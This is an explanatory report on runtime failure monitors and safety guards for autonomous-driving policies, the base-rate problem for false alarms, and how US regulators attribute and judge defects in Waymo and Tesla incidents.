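Unfamiliar inputs and unusual actions are still useful warning signs, particularly together. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robot monitor that raises an alarm only when both the observation and the action look abnormal. This requirement reduced false alarms on unfamiliar tasks that the robot completed, and the monitor still predicted 91% of failures. It is doubtful that the result carries over to driving, because neither the observation nor the action would look abnormal when a car holds its speed towards a stationary vehicle.

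### Predicting misbehaviour from camera images

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, an early monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs. Its main part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained it on images from normal driving in a simulator, so it rebuilds sunny roads well and other scenes badly.

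The monitor measures how badly it rebuilt an image by averaging the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the autoencoder returns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the reconstruction error is:

(0² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.017

Stocco and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and set the alarm threshold by choosing what share of normal images they would accept as false alarms. In one of their examples, the fitted distribution has a mean error of about 0.038. Accepting 5% false alarms puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting 1% raises it to about 0.065. While the car drives, the monitor averages the errors over several recent images and raises an alarm when the average passes the threshold. The averaging prevents a single odd image from triggering an alarm.

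SelfOracle was tested with three driving models on three simulated tracks, with added darkness, rain, snow and fog that were absent from the models' training data. An alarm counted as a prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

With the 5% threshold, the best version detected 405 of 526 such windows, or 77%. It also raised false alarms in 12% of the safe windows on the altered tracks, so only 28% of its alarms were correct. The stricter 1% threshold reduced false alarms to 5% but also reduced detection to 56%. The paper's results table lists a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in unaltered conditions for the version that detected 77%, but its introduction gives 1%.

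Predictions hardly worsened as the required warning time grew to six seconds, which surprised Stocco and colleagues. They suggest that this is partly because the bad weather built up gradually on every altered track. An alarm six seconds before a crash may therefore have been triggered only by heavy rain.

In a follow-up, *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella traced many false alarms to scenes that were new to the monitor but that the driving model handled well. They compared each alarm with a measure of driving quality, such as the car's distance from the middle of its lane. If the car was driving well, the monitor trained on the images that triggered the alarm and learned to treat them as normal. This greatly reduced false alarms without reducing the share of failures the monitor predicted. However,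 the method depends on the quality measure, and distance from the middle of the lane doesn't show whether a car is heading for a stationary vehicle.

### Monitors for newer policies

Newer monitors learn from examples of failure. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that reads the internal signals a driving policy produces for other road users, the car's own motion and the map. It gives each signal a risk score and combines the scores so that one strong warning is not lost among many weak ones. They trained it to recognise moments within two seconds of a failure and tested it on three end-to-end policies in Bench2Drive.

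The monitor caught 50% of failures for the policy DriveTransformer, 71% for VAD and 73% for UniAD, with false alarms on 5% of safe frames, or about three minutes in every hour of safe driving. Liang and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds for these results using the test routes. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, detection for DriveTransformer fell to 44%, below the 60% achieved by a simpler check on how abruptly the car's plans and controls changed.

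The average warning was between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero. For the failures the monitor did catch, that works out at 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. Whether this is long enough depends on the car's speed. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs v² ÷ 16 metres to stop and covers v × T metres during a warning of T seconds, so it can stop for a stationary obstacle if:

v ≤ 16 × T

A car that starts braking 1.4 seconds before a collision can stop in time from about 22 m/s (80 km/h). If a person has to take over and needs one second to react, only 0.4 seconds remain, enough to stop from about 23 km/h. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) found that even emergency braking could not prevent 22% to 28% of collisions with an object half a second ahead, but it could prevent all of them at the longer times tested.

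A monitor that looks further ahead can raise more false alarms. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor wrongly rejected 1% of sound trajectories when it looked one step ahead and 11% when it looked six steps ahead. However, the rate fell to 2% at eight steps.

A monitor may not need the policy's internal signals. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) predicted when the path planned by VAD, a driving policy, would average more than 2 m from the human driver's path. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a bad plan as more likely to deviate than a good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A monitor using internal signals scored 0.868, while one using the car's motion, route command and planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal signals to the second monitor did not clearly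 improve it, even when the researchers changed the target to closeness to other road users or contact with the road edge.

Some vision-language-action models generate an explanation of what they are about to do, which can also be checked. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared the explanations from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, with its planned paths. A language model judge scored how well each explanation matched the path's position relative to the lane. In one mismatch, the path turned left into the kerb.

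Yu and colleagues excluded 50 of 150 explanations as unreliable, for example because they described a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. They tested the monitors on the other 100, of which 9 came with an unsafe path. The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9, with 18 false alarms among the 91 safe paths. Their adaptation of SelfOracle flagged 3, with 16 false alarms. In the 2 cases the best monitor missed, the explanation accurately described the unsafe path, so checking for a mismatch between them could not have detected the problem.

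Nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. People had also removed the unreliable explanations beforehand, whereas a monitor in a car would have to filter them out automatically. One of the larger judges was also too slow, typically taking 3.75 seconds when Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. A faster judge nearly kept pace but raised 38 false alarms.

### What the training labels count

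A monitor that learns from examples of failure also learns the definition of failure used to choose them. Stocco and colleagues define misbehaviour broadly, as any breach of the system's requirements caused by the neural network, and accept that jerky steering could qualify, but their experiments count only collisions and leaving the road.

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify such a narrow label by arguing that the few kinds of disaster abnormal driving can end in are much easier to label than the endless forms it takes. They also consider abnormal behaviour that leads to no hazard to be of little interest.

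Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed driving. Bastola and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a competent simulated driver and trained a reward function to rank drives with less noise higher. A second model received the sensor data, actions and estimated rewards, and learned to predict which drives would end with the vehicle crashing or leaving the road. The researchers cut the ends off the training drives at random points so that the model would learn to recognise early signs of these failures.

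The final test used different labels, based on rules for zigzagging, sudden braking, sudden turns, frequent lane changes and tailgating. The monitor detected 90% of the drives labelled anomalous, 75% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 83%. These figures imply that about 44% of the test drives were anomalous and that the monitor flagged about 23% of the normal ones.

| Monitor | What counts as a failure | Detected | False alarms | Warning |
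|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle (Stocco and colleagues) | Crash or leaving the road | 77% | 12% of safe windows on altered tracks | At least 4 s |
| Internal signals (Liang and colleagues) | Collision, red light, stop sign or leaving the route | 50–73% | 5% of safe frames | 0.7–1.2 s, misses as zero |
| Explanation check (Yu and colleagues) | Path that human annotators judge hazardous | 7 of 9 | 18 of 91 safe paths | Not measured |
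| Learned reward (Bastola and colleagues) | Crash or leaving the road in training, listed manoeuvres in testing | 90% | About 23% of normal drives | Not measured |

The rows do not form a ranking, because the monitors were tested on different definitions of adverse behaviour. The labels for SelfOracle are based on outcomes, those of Liang and colleagues on a mix of outcomes and infractions, and those of Yu and colleagues on human judgement of the danger.

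Labelling only crashes and road departures as failures misses a car that passes a cyclist with centimetres to spare, drives past a stopped school bus, or forces another driver off the road and continues undamaged. Because luck affects whether a car crashes, a monitor trained on these labels also learns to treat the same driving as a failure when it ends in a crash and as normal when it does not.

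The rule-based test labels have the opposite fault. Sudden braking counts as an anomaly even when the car brakes for a child, and the threshold for a sudden turn comes from research on passenger discomfort. A high score on this test therefore shows that the monitor recognises abrupt driving, which may or may not be dangerous.

A monitor's statistical guarantee covers only the events that its label counts as unsafe. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the user set the largest share of unsafe paths that a monitor may miss. It labels a path unsafe only if a collision happens before the planned path ends, so the guarantee does not cover near misses.

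Research on robots offers a way to label failures that depends less on the outcome. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) dates a failure from the moment the policy makes an obvious mistake, or stalls so badly that someone has to intervene. If this label were applied to driving, a car heading for a stationary vehicle would count as failing even if the other vehicle moved away in time. But someone would have to decide when a competent driver would have intervened, which requires a reference driver.

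### Guards that correct a command

A guard goes further than an alarm by changing what the car does. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) places one between a trained policy, TFv6, and the car's controls. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed. Each rule limits the command, and if the policy's command exceeds a limit, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies all five rules.

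The command has one number for steering and one for speed, where +1 is full throttle and −1 is full braking. For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line, then compares it with the current speed:

safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

upper limit on the command = (safe speed − current speed) ÷ scaling speed

Suppose the line is 10 m away, the assumed braking rate is 4 m/s² and the scaling speed is 5 m/s. The safe speed is √80, or about 8.9 m/s. If the car is travelling at 11 m/s, the limit is (8.9 − 11) ÷ 5, or about −0.4. If the policy then outputs gentle acceleration, say +0.3, the car brakes moderately instead, and its steering stays the same.

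Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on 100 simulated routes with unfamiliar objects and layouts.

| Result on unfamiliar routes | Policy alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
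| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects but increased delay. On familiar routes, where the policy already drove well, the success rate fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The main scores for the policy alone came from a public leaderboard rather than a fresh run, so a difference this small may be due to chance. On unfamiliar routes, the driving score rose only from 79.5 to 80.0 because the added delay offset the avoided collisions.

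The guard works only if the perception system detects the hazard. It takes most of its information from the policy's network, so if the network classifies a red light as green, the policy and the guard make the same mistake. Obstacles are a partial exception, because the guard also checks radar for anything solid on the planned path. In one test, the guard intervened when the policy accelerated towards a painted wall it had interpreted as open road.

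The guard also cannot propose a better route. When the policy steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car there. The researchers count this as a timeout rather than a collision, but on a real road a car stopped in the oncoming lane is a hazard.

It also does not cover situations outside its five rules. None of the rules is about school buses, so it would let a car drive past one if the path ahead were clear. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds that guards based on distance and speed are not designed to catch a vision-language-action model's errors of meaning, such as misunderstanding which way to turn.

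### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can be accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because failures are so rare. Suppose that 1 window of driving in 10,000 precedes a failure, and that a monitor detects 95% of those windows and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. In a million windows:

- 100 precede a failure, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them.

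share of alarms that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

This is the base-rate problem, and it is hard to see in a test with many failures. On SelfOracle's altered tracks, about 1 in 17 labelled windows preceded a failure, so the same hypothetical monitor would perform very well there.

| Windows that precede a failure | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 17 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
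| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 120 million | 0.00008% |

The last row is closer to real driving. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) state in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that matching the average human driver in Germany means having fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. That is 120 million three-second windows. A car that fails in one of every 10,000 windows would fail about once every eight hours.

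False alarms are less of a problem in practice, partly because they tend to come in clusters, so 9,999 false windows would mean fewer than 9,999 separate interruptions. Some alarms that count as false under a crash label are also useful. If a monitor flags a car passing a stopped school bus and no child appears, the alarm will be recorded as false, even though the driving warranted it. Counting unsafe states as failures would raise the base rate and make a larger share of the alarms correct.

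Requiring two signs of trouble before raising an alarm also reduces false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, two independent monitors with the same error rates would catch 90% of failures if both had to agree, and 47% of their alarms would be correct. Real monitors are rarely independent, because they often rely on the same cameras. When Yu and colleagues required a mismatch in two consecutive plans, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

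### Braking or logging

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does after each one. In the example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor raises about 12 false alarms per hour if each window lasts three seconds. If every alarm triggered emergency braking, the car would brake hard for no reason about 105 times for each failure it detected. That would make sense only if preventing one failure were worth more than 105 needless emergency stops, each of which could cause a rear-end collision.

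Automatic braking therefore needs a much stricter trigger, such as a solid object on the planned path that the car can no longer avoid without braking. Weaker evidence can justify a milder response, such as easing off the throttle. This delays the car by a few seconds and rarely endangers anyone, so it may be worthwhile even if most of the alarms are false.

Yu and colleagues draw the same distinction for their explanation check. At the strictest threshold, 77% to 88% of alarms were right, but the monitor caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches. That setting suits a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre. At the loosest threshold, the monitor caught at least 88% of mismatches, but fewer than half of its alarms were right, so this setting suits only a minor response, such as saving the plan for review. In the test sample, 26% of plans were mismatched. If mismatches were rarer on the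 road, a smaller share of alarms would be right.

Logging alarms for later review takes little work for one car but a lot for a fleet. A fleet that drives four million miles a week at an average of 20 mph spends 200,000 hours on the road, and 12 false alarms an hour would produce 2.4 million recordings. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 500 people working full time. A company could instead have software sort the recordings first. A language-model judge that takes 3.75 seconds is fast enough to do this, though it is too slow to check every plan in a moving car.

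Reviewers can also look for behaviour that crash labels don't cover. Waymo's own monitoring detected a vehicle improperly passing a school bus without causing a collision. A monitor trained only on crashes would have had no example of that fault to learn from.

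## Responsibility for a deviation, and when a pattern is a defect

A recording of a car driving past a stopped school bus shows what the car did, but it may not show why. The driving policy may have caused the car to pass, or a person supervising the car or advising it remotely may have contributed. One recording also cannot show whether the event was an isolated mistake or a fault that the manufacturer must correct in every car. An investigator therefore has to determine separately whether the vehicle deviated from safe driving, whether its policy caused the deviation, and whether the behaviour is frequent or serious enough to make the system defective.

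RSS and NAVSIM's at-fault rule are of little use for finding the cause of a deviation, because they divide responsibility between road users, not among the people and software that control one car.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction on the same undivided road, where drivers going either way must stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed:

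1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same.

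No one crashed, but under a rule test the Waymo car deviated, as did the five other vehicles, because drivers in Texas must remain stopped until the bus's signals end. The cause of the deviation is harder to establish, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March 2026.

The policy did well at first by stopping when other drivers did not and requesting help instead of guessing. But it requested help with flashing lights and extended arms in clear weather and daylight, which suggests that it could not classify them confidently. It also carried out the passing itself. SAE International defines remote assistance as only information or advice, so the automated system was still driving and could in principle have stayed where it was.

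The agent gave a wrong answer to a factual question. How much blame the agent deserves depends on details the NTSB has not yet published, such as which images the agent saw, how clear they were and how long the agent had to reply. Four cars had already driven past the bus, which may have made it look as if the signals were off.

Waymo's engineers decided when a car requests help and what it may do with the reply. In this event, a single "No" was apparently enough to let the car proceed, even though a wrong "No" sends it past children who are boarding and a wrong "Yes" only keeps an empty car waiting for a minute or two.

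Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, its cars ask for help at one in 100, and agents wrongly answer "No" one time in 50. One car a week would then pass a bus on bad advice:

5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1

If two agents had to agree before the car moved, and their errors were independent, this would happen about once in 50 weeks. If both agents looked at the same poor image, their errors would not be fully independent, and the gain would be smaller. The car could also stay stopped as long as its own cameras detected something that looked like a stop arm.

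On the preliminary facts, the agent's mistake triggered the passing, and the design allowed a single mistake to cause it. Waymo could test this reading by showing the same images to other agents. If nearly all of them answered "Yes", the first agent made an individual mistake, and if many answered "No", the fault lies in what the system shows them. Waymo supplied the policy, the procedure and the assistance in either case, so the result would matter more for choosing a remedy than for deciding who must provide it.

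The cause also affects how to judge the December 2025 recall. That recall corrected software that moved cars out of a bus's way, whereas the January car moved because someone told it the signals were off. The correction could therefore have worked as intended without ending the passings. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's recall query will examine causes as well as the adequacy of the remedy.

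### When a supervising driver is at the wheel

Responsibility is harder to assign in a Level 2 car, where the software and a human driver can both control the vehicle within the same few seconds. On 6 July 2025 in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Local news reports had not mentioned the system.

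Without this finding, the crash would look like an ordinary human error, but the finding does not show why the car failed to stop. The software may have missed the sign, or the driver may have overridden the software by pressing the accelerator. If the software missed the sign, the driver also failed to brake. Tesla redacted parts of the report that might have helped outsiders tell which happened.

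In another fatal crash, in Texas in June 2026, a Tesla ran into a home and killed a woman inside. According to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the self-driving software was not at fault. Investigators can reach such a conclusion only with a timestamped record of the driver's and the software's commands.

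### Tesla's red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA is examining this division of control in PE25012, an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) that it opened on 7 October 2025. FSD steers, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights, but the versions under investigation are Level 2, so the driver must pay attention throughout and is responsible for obeying traffic law. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents when the investigation opened, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Some reports alleged more than one kind of violation, so the rows below overlap.

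| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Reports under the crash-reporting order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping, or not staying stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently stopped completely and then driven into the intersection. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection, but the cause may remain if the same software misreads similar signals elsewhere.

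By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, defines the alleged defect to include "attempted violations" and inadequate warnings of what the car is about to do. A car that starts to cross a red light counts even if the driver brakes in time. Such events are good evidence of what the driving policy does without correction, but a list of crashes or police citations would miss them.

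### Why warning and time matter

NHTSA wants to know whether FSD can act so unexpectedly that the driver's supervision fails. A driver who is meant to guard against the software's mistakes cannot do so when a mistake leaves no time to respond.

Suppose a car waiting at a red light pulls away at 2 m/s², and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 1 m before the brakes act and stops about 0.3 m later. An attentive driver could prevent a crash with crossing traffic, but not the infraction if the stop line was half a metre ahead. Now suppose the car moves into an opposing lane at 15 m/s while another car approaches at the same speed from 45 m away. The cars would meet in 1.5 seconds, so after reacting the driver would have half a second to avoid a head-on collision.

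In the letter, the agency asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include what the software perceived, planned and displayed, whether it warned the driver, and how the driver steered, braked or accelerated. Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. An investigator could use this information to distinguish a driver who ignored a clear warning from one who had no chance to respond.

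A manufacturer may still be responsible when the driver had enough time to react, as an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, showed. NHTSA analysed 109 crashes in detail and estimated how long the hazard had been visible before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
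| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Yet in a related group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These samples leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and avoided a crash, so they cannot show how often supervision fails.

NHTSA found that, in certain circumstances, Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision, and said that Tesla's own recall report supported this. Driver carelessness does not rule out a defect. Inattention is a foreseeable result of a car that drives itself well most of the time, so a manufacturer that relies on drivers' attention has to design the system to maintain it.

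PE25012 raises a different possibility, that FSD sometimes acts too suddenly for even an attentive driver to respond. If so, better monitoring of the driver's eyes would not be an adequate remedy.

### Where the Tesla investigations stand

Tesla was due to answer the letter by 19 January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most answers to 23 February. Tesla had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Many of the records were unrelated, so that number is not a count of violations. Tesla also said it could process only about ten relevant incidents a week for the detailed questions, and expected to ask for more time. NHTSA does not appear to have closed or advanced PE25012 by early December 2026.

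News reports sometimes confuse PE25012 with a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which NHTSA opened in October 2024 after crashes in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. NHTSA upgraded that case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

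The March upgrade of the visibility case does not mean that NHTSA has reached any view about red lights, because that case concerns what the cameras can detect and whether the software identifies its own limits. Red lights fall under PE25012, which concerns how the car responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

### From incidents to a defect

The United States decides most of these questions after cars are on the road. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with Europe, where authorities must approve a type of vehicle before companies can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act later if it finds a safety defect.

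Under the federal vehicle safety statute, a defect can be in a vehicle's "performance" as well as in its parts, so software behaviour qualifies. The defect must also relate to safety, which the statute describes as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents occurring because of the design, construction, or performance" of a vehicle. This definition does not mention traffic law, so a car can have a defect without breaking a traffic rule. Running a red light is strong evidence of an unreasonable risk, but an infraction is not automatically a defect.

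In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, and that "significant" means any number that is more than trivial. The number required depends on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. The court also counted failures caused by foreseeable owner misuse, which is consistent with NHTSA's later reasoning about inattentive Autopilot drivers.

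An NHTSA investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to an engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, calls the engineering analysis a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. A manufacturer can recall its vehicles sooner, as Waymo did over how its vehicles behaved around school buses while NHTSA's investigation was still a preliminary evaluation.

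The agency can also close a case without a recall. It investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car at low speed by remote control, and Tesla released six software updates during the investigation. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that the agency closed the case because of "low incident occurrence and low incident severity".

### What a software recall does

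A recall is a legal procedure in which the manufacturer reports a defect to NHTSA, notifies owners and corrects the fault without charge. For software, the manufacturer may send the correction over the air, so the car can be fixed without going back to a workshop. Waymo owned the affected cars and had updated all of them before it filed the recall, so the filing did not change how they drove.

The recall procedure still puts the manufacturer's account of the cause on the public record and gives the regulator a stated remedy to check. With an ordinary update, a company can change its cars' behaviour without explaining what was wrong. In the PE25012 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether it will file a recall for each relevant update and, if not, to give its technical or legal basis for declining.

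Companies reasonably object to treating every correction as a recall. They update driving software often, and many updates improve behaviour that was already safe. A recall for each one would make the serious cases harder to notice. The statute limits recalls to defects that create an unreasonable risk, so whether an update should count as a recall depends on how dangerous the earlier version was.

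### Acting on one infraction

The defect process is too slow and too broad to deal with a single illegal turn. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. California had already passed a law for such cases. Since July 2026, it has allowed a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer.

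The notice alerts the company and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants, and can restrict or suspend, the permits that driverless cars need. Unlike a conventional traffic ticket, it carries no fine. A notice might lead only to a correction, but a series of similar ones could show a pattern.

Once Britain's scheme is in force, the government will also be able to penalise a company for one infraction without first proving a defect in the whole fleet. One infraction would not show that the vehicle had failed the authorisation standard, because that standard concerns the risk of infractions. Under the Act, whether a vehicle may operate therefore depends on its rate of infractions.

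These procedures also differ on attribution. An officer who saw the car pass the bus in Austin would need to establish only that it did so. To find a defect, NHTSA would have to explain why it happened, because retraining the policy would not fix an unreliable remote answer.

### Fewer violations than human drivers

Manufacturers often answer concerns about a particular behaviour by comparing rates. Waymo did so in response to concerns about school buses, and Tesla's executives have made a broader claim. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, Tesla's chief financial officer called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one.

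These comparisons rest on a sound argument. Every driving system and every person makes some mistakes. If a single infraction counted as a defect, no automated vehicle could stay on the road, and injuries might increase, as they might have if Waymo had suspended its service in Austin.

But the comparison has to be fair, and the senators identify several problems with Tesla's. The company compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with human crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are more common. Suppose that over a given distance, human drivers have six crashes that require towing and two in which an airbag deploys. A fleet that drove exactly like them would also have two airbag crashes, and comparing those with the six towing crashes would make it look three times as safe.

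Tesla also compared fairly new cars with the whole US fleet. It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of it, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD eight seconds before a collision, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla does not. These choices favour Tesla, but the senators do not calculate a corrected rate, so FSD could still be safer than an average driver, by a smaller margin than Tesla reported.

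Federal data cannot settle this, because NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage under the order. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to rank companies. In PE25012 it has asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD engaged. Until those figures are public, 58 incidents among 2.9 million vehicles are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs, because complaints cover an unknown share of events.

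### Judging the kind of mistake

A fleet may have a defect even when its violation rate is accurately measured and lower than that of human drivers. Suppose human drivers illegally pass two in every 100 stopped school buses, and a fleet illegally passes one in every 1,000. The fleet's rate is one-twentieth of the human rate, but if it meets 5,000 stopped buses a week, it still illegally passes five of them.

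The passings by human drivers involve many separate people who were distracted, impatient or unsure of the law, and no single correction would stop them all. The fleet's five passings may share one cause, such as a wrongly ordered priority in the software. If the company knows the cause and can easily remove it, leaving it in place exposes children to a risk with no corresponding benefit. It is hard to call that risk reasonable merely because other drivers are worse.

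Someone who defends judging by rates could reply that almost any mistake looks like a distinct, correctable kind of mistake if described narrowly enough, so a regulator that treated each description as a separate defect could always find another. "Passing a school bus" might happen once in 1,000 encounters, "passing after a wrong remote answer" once in 100,000, and "passing this bus on this street" only once.

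Narrow descriptions can also reveal a danger that an average hides. Suppose FSD ran one red light in every 10,000 overall, but nearly all of those violations happened at a few junctions where it usually misread the signal. A commuter who used one of those junctions every morning would face the fault almost daily. The reports from Joppa make this more than a theoretical possibility. A description is useful when it names a recurring condition that engineers can reproduce, because the failure rate under that condition is a better guide to the risk than the fleet average.

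NHTSA uses both kinds of evidence. Under its 2016 guidance on automated safety technologies, low frequency carries less weight when the possible harm is severe. This is consistent with the agency's decision to close the case about moving parked cars while pursuing the ones about school buses and red lights. The petition about Tesla robotaxis in school zones tests how far the agency will apply this guidance, because the case so far consists of four reported incidents and no crashes.

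A fleet that breaks a rule less often than human drivers can still be defective under US law, because the statute concerns unreasonable risk from a vehicle's design or performance and does not make the average driver the standard. The case for calling a pattern a defect is strongest where the cause is known, the possible harm is grave and a correction is available. Where engineers cannot find a common cause, or can remove one mistake only by adding others, the overall rate of violations is the better guide. For example, a car that waited for confirmation at every parked bus would illegally pass fewer school buses but might block traffic often enough to cause crashes.
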